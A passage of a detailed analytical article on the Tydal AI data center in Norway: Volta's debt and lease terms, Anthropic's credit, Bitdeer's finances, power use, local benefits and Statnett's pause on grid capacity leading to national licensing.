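Anthropic's own credit is part of the explanation. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026) reports that the rating agency KBRA rated Anthropic BB+ in June, one step below investment grade. In October Anthropic was raising about $60 billion to buy Google's TPUs, and Blackstone, a private investment firm, agreed to provide $9 billion of the riskier part at 10% interest. If Anthropic has to pay 10% on some of its debt, a new company that depends on Anthropic's payments is unlikely to pay less.

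Volta's lenders had an advantage over CoreWeave's because Volta's loan and its customer contract both last six years. The customer contracts behind CoreWeave's August loan last about three years on average and the debt lasts five, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), so CoreWeave's lenders have to count on the company finding new customers for used chips. But CoreWeave guarantees its loan with the rest of its business, and Volta has hardly any other business. Volta's lenders were also paying for unfinished halls and uninstalled chips.

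李 doubts that the chips are good collateral. Their resale value depends on demand, on how fast Nvidia improves its products and on whether anyone wants to buy tens of thousands at once. All three would probably get worse in any slump that stopped Anthropic from paying. The missing credit rating also rules out some lenders.

John Yovanovic, who runs leveraged finance at MetLife Investment Management, makes a different argument, quoted by 财联社. He is concerned about the year and a half of borrowing still to come, though he doesn't think AI borrowers have become less creditworthy over the past year. If companies keep agreeing to pay more to borrow, each new loan makes the older ones worth less, so an investor does better by waiting. Goldman's figures support his argument. The average price of high-yield data center bonds fell from 101 cents on the dollar in June to nearly 95 in October, and Goldman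 expected more than $300 billion of data center bonds in 2027.

The case for lending is that AI labs can afford to borrow. Rich Privorotsky of Goldman, citing Broadcom's chief executive Hock Tan, argues that demand for compute still exceeds supply and that labs with large revenues can bear expensive financing. Broadcom sells chips to Anthropic, and Goldman earns fees on these loans. Blackstone told its partners that it expected Anthropic to get an investment-grade rating after going public, which would make Anthropic's debt much cheaper.

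If Blackstone is right, Volta would want to replace its loan with a cheaper one. Borrowing $3.7 billion at 7% instead of 11% would save nearly $150 million in the first year. The lenders prepared for this by adding a penalty for early repayment, so Volta wouldn't keep all of the saving.

Goldman's forecasts also allow a rough check on the price. Its credit strategists expected about 5% of American leveraged loans to default in 2027, with lenders recovering 56 cents on the dollar. That implies an average loss of 2.2% a year. Volta pays 6.5 points over the benchmark plus the discount, so its lenders would be well paid even if it were twice as risky as the average borrower. But a lender with only a few loans can't rely on the average, and Volta has one site and one announced customer. If either fails, the loss could be far larger than 2.2%.

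Volta probably did well to borrow in October. Faisal (2026), in *CoreWeave Lines Up a $4.5 Billion Meta-Backed Loan at 7%*, put the yield on CoreWeave's own bonds at 18% by late November. Yet investors placed more than $8 billion of orders for CoreWeave's next loan, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). Meta is the customer for the chips behind that loan. Lenders were still funding AI data centers, but they cared a great deal about who would pay.

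### Rent after the sixth year

Volta owes Bitdeer about $1.2 billion of rent for years seven to ten, when it has no known customer. That is close to the $1.3 billion in letters of credit, but neither company has linked the two figures. The loan backing the letters lasts only until October 2032, more than four years before Volta can leave the lease. If Volta repays that loan with its deposit, it will need new collateral to keep the letters in place. Landlords normally insist on the right to claim the money if a tenant lets a letter of credit lapse, and Bitdeer presumably did too.

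The chip loan should be paid off by then. To cover the rent and electricity, Volta would need about $1.08 per chip-hour if it rented out all 36,000 chips for every hour of the year, or about $1.35 if a fifth of them sat idle.

The table shows what Volta would earn if the market price of its chips fell steadily from $5.30 by the same percentage every year.

| Fall in price each year | Price per chip-hour in year 7 | Income, years 7 to 10 | After rent and electricity |
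|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1.99 | $2.0 billion | $0.6 billion profit |
| 20% | $1.39 | $1.3 billion | $0.1 billion loss |
| 25% | $0.94 | $0.8 billion | $0.6 billion loss |
| 35% | $0.40 | $0.3 billion | $1.1 billion loss |

Recent prices fit more than one of these cases. In June 2025 Amazon cut its standard price for renting Nvidia's H100 chips by 44%, about two years after introducing them, an average fall of 25% a year. But in January 2026, when chips were scarce, it raised the price of some reserved Nvidia chips by about 15%. The average fall over six years depends on how long the shortage lasts and how much better each new generation is. For chips as old as Volta's will be in 2033, a fall of 20% to 25% a year seems more likely than 15%, so income from the old chips will probably cover only part of the rent.

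Volta doesn't have to keep the old chips. It could fill the halls with newer ones if it finds a customer that lenders trust, or sublet the space if the lease allows it. Its rent in year seven will be about $192 per kilowatt per month. If data center power is still scarce in Norway, another company might pay that, and the gap would cost Volta nothing. The tenant is a Volta subsidiary, and the published terms don't mention a guarantee from the parent company. If old chips are nearly worthless and there is plenty of empty data center space, Volta might let the subsidiary default, and Bitdeer would have to rely on the letters of credit.

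### Bitdeer's half of the bill

Bitdeer had $213.7 million in cash on 30 September, down from $496.3 million three months earlier. It lost $125.5 million in the third quarter, according to Joseph Griffin of Ticker Report. That loss includes depreciation, and Bitdeer's earnings before such items were positive, so most of the drop in cash must have come from spending on construction and equipment. At the same rate, Bitdeer would have run out of cash before the first halls at Tydal were due on 31 December.

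The loss had little to do with Tydal. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026) attributes the weaker margin to growth in the mining business, which raised electricity, depreciation, staffing and hosting costs. The lower bitcoin price held back revenue at the same time.

In the spring Bitdeer had covered such gaps by selling new shares, but by November its share price had fallen so far that this was very expensive. The shares traded at $12.24 on the morning of the Volta announcement and at $9.63 around 20 August, according to InTickers' *Bitdeer Technologies Group (BTDR) Stock Analysis*. In November the cryptocurrency company Tether bought 3.72 million shares for about $2.69 each, according to CoinLab's *Tether buys $10M more Bitdeer shares, stake now 17.9%* (2026). At that price Bitdeer was worth roughly $730 million, or two and a half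 years of Volta's average rent. To raise $500 million, it would have had to issue about two-thirds more shares.

Borrowing against the lease makes more sense. Bitdeer said in August that it had engaged banks for a Tydal financing and expected it to raise significantly more than the site needed. Other landlords' bonds give an idea of the price. Three of them borrowed in 2026 for data centers that they had leased to CoreWeave:

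- In June, Applied Digital paid 7%, according to Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*.
- In July, Galaxy Digital paid 10%, according to Octus' *CoreWeave Gets Caught in an AI Implosion*. An AI-focused hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, collapsed soon afterwards.
- In September, an affiliate of Blue Owl paid 9.25% for a site in Virginia, according to 赵 (2026), in *AI算力融资正被重新定价*.

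The Virginia site is the closest match to Tydal. It has 76 IT megawatts and a 15-year lease worth $2.94 billion, and its owners borrowed $1.1 billion, or 5.6 times the average yearly rent. The same multiple at Tydal would give about $1.6 billion of debt, so Bitdeer's hope of raising more than $500 million was realistic. At 9.25%, interest on $500 million would be $46 million a year, less than a quarter of the first year's operating income of about $210 million.

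S&P rated the Virginia bond BB- and named dependence on a single tenant with a weak credit rating as a key risk. Volta is a weaker tenant than CoreWeave, but the letters of credit should help, because a lender with a claim on them would have $1.3 billion of bank promises behind a $500 million loan. Bitdeer therefore has a strong reason to make sure the banks issue the letters before it borrows.

Bitdeer also has to divide its money between Tydal and its own AI cloud. On 30 September, it reported $2.9 billion of signed cloud orders and said it had secured about 332 IT megawatts for the cloud business. Volta's chip loan comes to about $31 million per IT megawatt. At that rate, filling all 332 megawatts with chips would cost around $10 billion, far more than Bitdeer could borrow against Tydal. Bitdeer won't have to fill them all at once, but it could be tempted to use the Tydal loan for chips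 elsewhere.

If Bitdeer runs short of money, Volta has a strong financial reason to help. For each month the whole site is late, Volta would lose about $139 million in payments from Anthropic and still owe $34 million in interest on the chip loan. Paying some of the rent in advance would cost Volta less, if its lenders allowed it.

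## Construction, electricity and the municipality, August to December 2026

On 20 November, Viseth reported that many hundreds of people were working at the Tydal construction site, which Haakon Bryhni, the chairman of Tydal Data Center, called an anthill. The schedule was very tight, with operations due to start at New Year, consistent with the lease's target of 31 December for Volta's first halls.

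Neither Bitdeer nor Volta appears to have announced since then that the first halls are ready. The highlights of Bitdeer's third-quarter results on 24/7 Wall St. mention the 121 IT megawatts but give no completion date. There is also no public report of Vera Rubin racks arriving. The first half needs about 250 of them if Volta splits its 36,000 chips evenly. The lack of reports is only weak evidence of a delay, because Volta has had the money for the racks since mid-October and suppliers rarely announce individual shipments.

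Before a handover, contractors usually test the power and cooling at full load by running electric heaters in the empty halls, and any faults take time to fix. A handover in late December or January seems most likely. That would still fit the forecast Bitdeer's strategy chief, Haris Basit, made in February that the first chips would be in regular use in early 2027.

The last two halls, with 47 gross megawatts, are due in the second half of 2027. Bryhni told Viseth that he had set aside a quarter of the capacity for his own projects. He probably means these two halls, since they make up 26% of the 180-megawatt total. But Bitdeer has been keeping them for its AI cloud, and Bryhni only chairs a subsidiary, so Bitdeer will decide how they are used.

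Another of Bryhni's figures can't be right. He said Volta was investing about ten times the value of the lease, or 500 billion kroner (about $53 billion), in Tydal. The computers seem to cost $4 billion to $5 billion (38 to 48 billion kroner), which is about the value of the lease, so the 500 billion may have an extra zero.

### The grid operator's pause

On 9 November, Statnett, the state-owned company that runs Norway's transmission grid, stopped reserving capacity for new data centers until 1 August 2027 at the latest. The pause nearly affected the project. Statnett wanted to keep the grid stable while it worked on new technical requirements, according to *Norway's Grid Hits Pause* (Teige, 2026).

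The pause also applied to some projects that already had a reservation. Sævold (2026) explains in *Forvirret av datasenter-frysen?* that a project's stage of construction decides whether it gets power or has to wait. Bryhni called the eight months an eternity in the AI industry. Four days later, Sævold (2026) reported in *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen* that only 6 of the 24 reservations with a connection date before 1 August could go ahead as normal.

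Tydal is presumably one of the six. According to Viseth, a stop could have put the data center in breach of contract, but after a few hectic hours it became clear that Tydal could start as planned.

Statnett's pause could affect Tydal even though the site had been drawing power since 2021, because it covers new applications for approval of a facility's functionality as well as new reservations, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026). Statnett uses this approval to check that a customer's equipment won't disturb the grid. An AI cluster's power use is much less steady than a bitcoin mine's, so the rebuilt site probably needed a new approval for power it already had.

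### How much electricity Tydal will use

Tydal has two grid connections, so the data center can keep running after a fault on one if the other can carry the load. Lines to the rest of Norway and to Sweden carry away surplus hydro and wind power from the local grid and bring in power when local production is low.

The table assumes that each version of the site runs at full power all year, and that Norway generates about 155 terawatt-hours, as it does in a fairly normal year. (A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours.)

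| Version of the site | Gross megawatts | Terawatt-hours a year | Share of Norwegian generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine in 2024 | 50 | 0.44 | 0.3% |
| Mine in early 2026 | 225 | 1.97 | 1.3% |
| Volta's halls | 133 | 1.17 | 0.8% |
| Whole AI campus | 180 | 1.58 | 1.0% |

Bryhni says 180 megawatts is about half of what Trondheim uses, as Evertiq reported in October. That would put the city's average at 360 megawatts, or nearly 3.2 terawatt-hours a year. Trondheim has a little over 200,000 residents, so the comparison implies about 15,000 kilowatt-hours per resident, including shops, offices and public buildings, which is plausible. Volta's halls alone would use about 37% as much as the city. Actual consumption should be somewhat lower, because the chips won't all run at full power all year.

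Whether the Tydal AI campus adds to Norway's electricity demand depends on the year used for comparison. The campus will need 45 megawatts less than the mine did in early 2026, which would save up to 0.4 terawatt-hours a year. But it will need 130 megawatts more than the mine did in 2024, before Bitdeer expanded it from 50 megawatts.

An AI data center is also less likely than a mine to cut its electricity use when power is scarce. Bitdeer spent about half of its mining revenue on electricity at the end of 2025, so it would have had good reason to switch off its mining machines if the price had doubled. At Tydal, a doubling would cost Volta about $51 million a year, or 3% of what Anthropic pays, so Volta would keep the chips running. In a cold, dry winter, the mine would probably have given its power back to the market, whereas with an AI data center other customers would have to cut their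 use.

Bryhni proposes letting the data center "breathe" with the grid by running on batteries when power is scarce. He told Viseth that Tydal is getting the largest battery in the Nordic countries, able to power the whole campus at 180 megawatts, and a high-voltage capacitor bank to smooth the chips' uneven power demand.

How much this helps depends on how long the battery can supply power, which isn't public. A battery that can supply 180 megawatts for an hour has to store at least 180 megawatt-hours. It could get the site through an hour-long morning peak, but recharging it would add to demand later in the day. It would help little in a dry year, when Norway's reservoirs may be short of water for months.

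### What "100 percent renewable" means

Tydal Data Center says the site will run on "100 percent renewable hydropower", Digi.no reported in August. Because a shared grid can't direct one hydroelectric plant's output to one data center, the chips will use whatever mix of electricity is flowing through central Norway at the time, including wind power and some imports. That mix is almost entirely renewable whatever contract Tydal signs, since nearly 90% of Norway's electricity comes from hydropower and most of the rest from wind.

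Contractually, a claim to use renewable electricity depends on certificates called guarantees of origin. A renewable power producer receives one for every megawatt-hour it generates and may sell it separately from the electricity. A buyer who cancels the certificate can describe a megawatt-hour of its own consumption as renewable. Norwegian producers sell many of their certificates abroad, so even a company next to a Norwegian dam can't properly claim the hydropower unless it has the certificates.

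Volta's halls would need about 1.17 million certificates a year at full load. At an example price of one euro each, they would cost about €1.2 million a year, a small addition to the electricity bill. It isn't clear whether Bitdeer or Volta has bought any.

Neither version of the claim accounts for how the power would otherwise be used. If Tydal used less, Norway could export more electricity or keep more water in its reservoirs, and a gas plant in another country might run a little less. The direct emissions from Tydal's electricity are very low, but using it still has some effect on emissions elsewhere.

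### What the municipality expects

Tydal municipality expects the data center to create more than 100 permanent jobs, with more in related services. The municipality has 770 residents, so that is about one permanent job for every eight people. The figure excludes construction crews, most of whom will leave when the halls are finished. Some permanent staff may live elsewhere and commute or work in shifts, so the population could grow by less than the number of new jobs.

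According to Evertiq, Jens Arne Kvello, a municipal leader from the Centre Party, told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that a rural municipality usually has to offer support to attract a business, but here it is the other way round. The municipality sees only advantages in the project.

No forecast of the municipality's income from the data center seems to be public, but property tax gives an idea of the scale. Norwegian municipalities may tax commercial property at up to 0.7% of its value each year. If assessors valued the halls at $500 million and Tydal charged the full rate, it would collect $3.5 million a year, or about 33 million kroner, which is over 40,000 kroner per resident. The computers cost several times as much as the halls but would add nothing, because production equipment is normally exempt.

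The state can expect more from Norway's 22% tax on company profits, which would be up to $46 million on the lease's first-year operating income of $210 million. Bitdeer can deduct depreciation and some interest, so the actual tax will be well below that, especially in the early years.

*New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that data centers in Norway have created disappointingly few jobs for the electricity they use. If the estimate of 100 permanent jobs holds, the full Tydal campus will have about one for every 1.8 megawatts. That is a poor return for Norway as a whole, which could use the power in other industries. It may still be an excellent deal for Tydal, because the municipality gets the tax on the halls and many of the jobs but bears only a tiny part of the cost of scarcer electricity.

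Fyresdal, a municipality of about 1,265 residents in Telemark in southern Norway, has even higher hopes for its own large data center. Sævold (2026) reports in *Datasenter skal øke sysselsettingen i Fyresdal med 50 prosent* that the project is supposed to raise employment there by half. The mayor, Erik Skjervagen of the Labour Party, told Holmquist (2026) in *Den lille bygda rigger seg for Norges største datasenter* that he would be disappointed if it didn't bring many hundreds of new residents. Enthusiasts compare the project with Rjukan, where the industrial company Norsk Hydro built a town around hydropower a century ago. But data centers don't need the large workforce that Hydro's factories did, which makes Tydal's forecast of 100 jobs more plausible than Fyresdal's hopes.

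### Greenhouses and waste heat

Tydal Data Center has built a road, heating pipes, fiber and ducts for power cables to a nearby plot that the municipality owns, although Norwegian rules don't require a data center's owner to use its waste heat. Bryhni would like to see greenhouses there, growing tomatoes, cucumbers and perhaps mangoes.

The cooling water should leave the chips at up to about 55°C, which is warm enough for a greenhouse. Growers now burn propane for both heat and the carbon dioxide their plants need. Bryhni says this will be illegal from 2031, and a data center can replace only the heat. This may be why he also talks about turning wood chips into charcoal, which gives off carbon dioxide, and farming Arctic char on land, which would supply water rich in carbon dioxide and plant nutrients.

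Even a successful greenhouse project on the municipal plot would use only a small part of the heat. If a hectare of greenhouse needs 2 megawatts on the coldest days, ten hectares would use 20 megawatts, about a sixth of what Volta's chips give off. In summer the greenhouses would need far less. The rest of the heat will go to the outdoor coolers.

### The million GPU hours

Bryhni has also promised computing time to Norwegian researchers. In August, *Tydal gir en million GPU-timer til NTNU og Simula* (Fossen, 2026) reported a gift of one million GPU hours, worth 100 million kroner, to the technical university NTNU in Trondheim and the research institute Simula. One GPU hour is the use of one graphics chip for an hour. Bryhni studied at NTNU and works at Simula. He plans to give away another million hours, perhaps to public agencies and startups.

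The gift's stated value is about $10.50 per chip-hour, roughly twice Anthropic's average price of $5.30. At Anthropic's price, the gift would be worth about 50 million kroner. Volta's chips could together provide a million chip-hours in 28 hours.

The gift is still large for the researchers. Olivia, the supercomputer that Bryhni says Norwegian AI researchers rely on now, has 448 Nvidia graphics chips, which provide 3.9 million chip-hours a year if they run constantly. The gift adds about a quarter of that, and effectively more if the hours are on newer, faster chips.

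The researchers may have to wait for it. Bitdeer has said that all 121 IT megawatts in Volta's halls will serve a single lab, so the hours will probably have to come from the two later halls or from Bitdeer's AI cloud in another country. If Bitdeer leases the later halls to another tenant, Bryhni will need a different source.

Most of what Tydal expects is not known to be binding on anyone:

| Benefit or plan | How firm it is |
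|---|---|
| Volta's two halves | Signed lease, with target dates |
| The last 47 gross megawatts | Bitdeer's plan, which it can change |
| Over 100 permanent jobs | A forecast |
| Heat for food production | Pipes in place, but no known user |
| Property tax | Required by law if the municipality levies it |
| First million GPU hours | A public promise whose terms are unknown |
| Second million GPU hours | An intention |

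### From local approval to national licensing

Norway had no comprehensive rules for data centers until 1 January 2025, when a new regulation took effect. According to *Data Centre Regulation* (Røv and Skudal, 2026), it gave the authorities a complete overview of the country's data centers and tightened the rules on security and preparedness. But municipalities still decided, under the planning and building law, whether anyone could build a data center.

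Critics wanted more national control. In May 2025 Sofie Marhaug, a member of parliament for the left-wing Red Party, asked the government for a list of every data center case at Statnett, including each center's location and expected consumption, as recorded in *Svar på spørsmål nr. 2086*. Later that year, Kirsti Bergstø, Lars Haltbrekken and four other members from the Socialist Left Party proposed a national licensing system. Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)* lists their criteria, which included benefit to society, use of waste heat, and openness about a data center's owners and customers. Tekna (2025), a union with 117,000 members in science and technology, agreed that local approval gave too little national oversight.

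Parliament took a more limited step on 12 March 2026, asking the government to assess the effects of further growth and to propose a ban on new cryptocurrency mining centers, according to Schjødt's *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament*.

The energy regulator, the Norwegian Water Resources and Energy Directorate (NVE), had a narrower role, which was to license electrical installations. NVE's *Anleggskonsesjon* (2025), for example, allows Aker Nscale to build and run such installations for data centers near Narvik until 2075. Such a license determines who may operate the transformers, but it doesn't set priorities among data centers, factories and other users of the same power.

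Statnett couldn't easily rank them either, because Norwegian grid companies have a general duty to connect customers. In May 2026 RME, NVE's grid regulator, questioned Statnett about this duty in the far north. Statnett's *Svarbrev* (2026) replied in June that new reservations there were on hold, but existing ones would stand. In a second letter, Statnett (2026) warned that rapid growth in demand made it more likely that customers in the north would temporarily have to cut their use when there was little wind. Tydal lies well south of that area, but by November Statnett had extended the pause to data centers nationwide.

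### The November plan and the case against it

Growing demand for grid capacity explains the change. *Data centers in Norway*, an introduction by the law firm BAHR from about 2025, put reserved capacity for data centers at 2,392 megawatts, with another 4,450 in the queue. By November 2026 both had roughly doubled, to 4,200 megawatts reserved and 9,100 in the queue, according to InternetUA's *У Норвегії призупиняють доступ до електромережі для нових центрів обробки даних* (2026). Data centers already in operation had only 800 megawatts.

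Statnett puts current demand at 25,000 megawatts, and it would rise by about half if Norway built everything with a reservation or a place in the queue. Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026) reports requests for another 18,000 megawatts on top of that. Developers often apply for more sites than they will build, so these totals exaggerate future consumption. They still show why Statnett couldn't keep allocating capacity on a first-come, first-served basis.

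On the day the pause began, Energy Minister Terje Aasland and Digitalization Minister Torgeir Micaelsen announced a national licensing system. Aasland said it was no longer "desirable or possible" to supply every data center that wanted to come to Norway. The government aims to have the requirements ready by autumn 2027 and doesn't expect to license cryptocurrency mining. It is also considering state ownership. Norway's News in English says the plan may help the minority Labour government get its budget through parliament.

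Micaelsen had replaced Karianne Tung in September. Tung's strategy had presented data centers as a source of jobs and secure digital services, and Micaelsen still calls them critical infrastructure. The government continues to believe Norway needs data centers but no longer trusts developers and municipalities to decide how many.

Breivik (2026), in *Nå må vi ta grep om datasentrene*, urges the government to use the pause well. Officials are warning of a power shortage within a few years and of higher electricity bills. However, the pause doesn't stop data centers from burning gas to make their own power. If developers did that on a large scale, Norway would protect its grid but increase its emissions.

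Bryhni has a reasonable case that Tydal is one of the better projects. Bitdeer reused an existing grid connection, the new campus needs less power than the mine did at its peak, and the battery could relieve the grid for short periods. He told Viseth that the site already follows Statnett's latest technical requirements and should meet many of the licensing conditions. Tydal also does well on location, and Teknologirådet's *Data Centres in Norway* argues that the effects of data centers depend on where companies build them, as well as on how they build them, how many they build and on what terms.

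The data center does less well on openness and ownership. A Singapore company owns the site, an English company rents it, and the reported customer is American. Bryhni says that projects of this size need international capital and that Norwegians still sit on Tydal Data Center's board, but he also thinks it would have been wise, for Norway's sake, to keep his half. Norway can still tax and regulate the data center, but most of the profit after tax goes abroad, and the Norwegian board members can't change that if the owner disagrees. The Socialist Left's proposed rule on customers would also have been awkward for Tydal, because its agreement forbids Bryhni to name the AI lab.

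Parliament has separately given the government a way to move a project ahead of others, under the new section 3-8 of the Energy Act. The law firm CMS notes that these decisions can take away capacity that other companies have reserved, though lawmakers intended the section as a narrow exception. Tydal should be less exposed than a project that is still only planned, because it is already connected.

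The last 47 gross megawatts are harder to predict because Bitdeer plans to finish them in the second half of 2027, when the licensing rules are due. The mine's old connection was large enough to supply them, but the government has not yet decided whether a new hall at an existing site will need a license.
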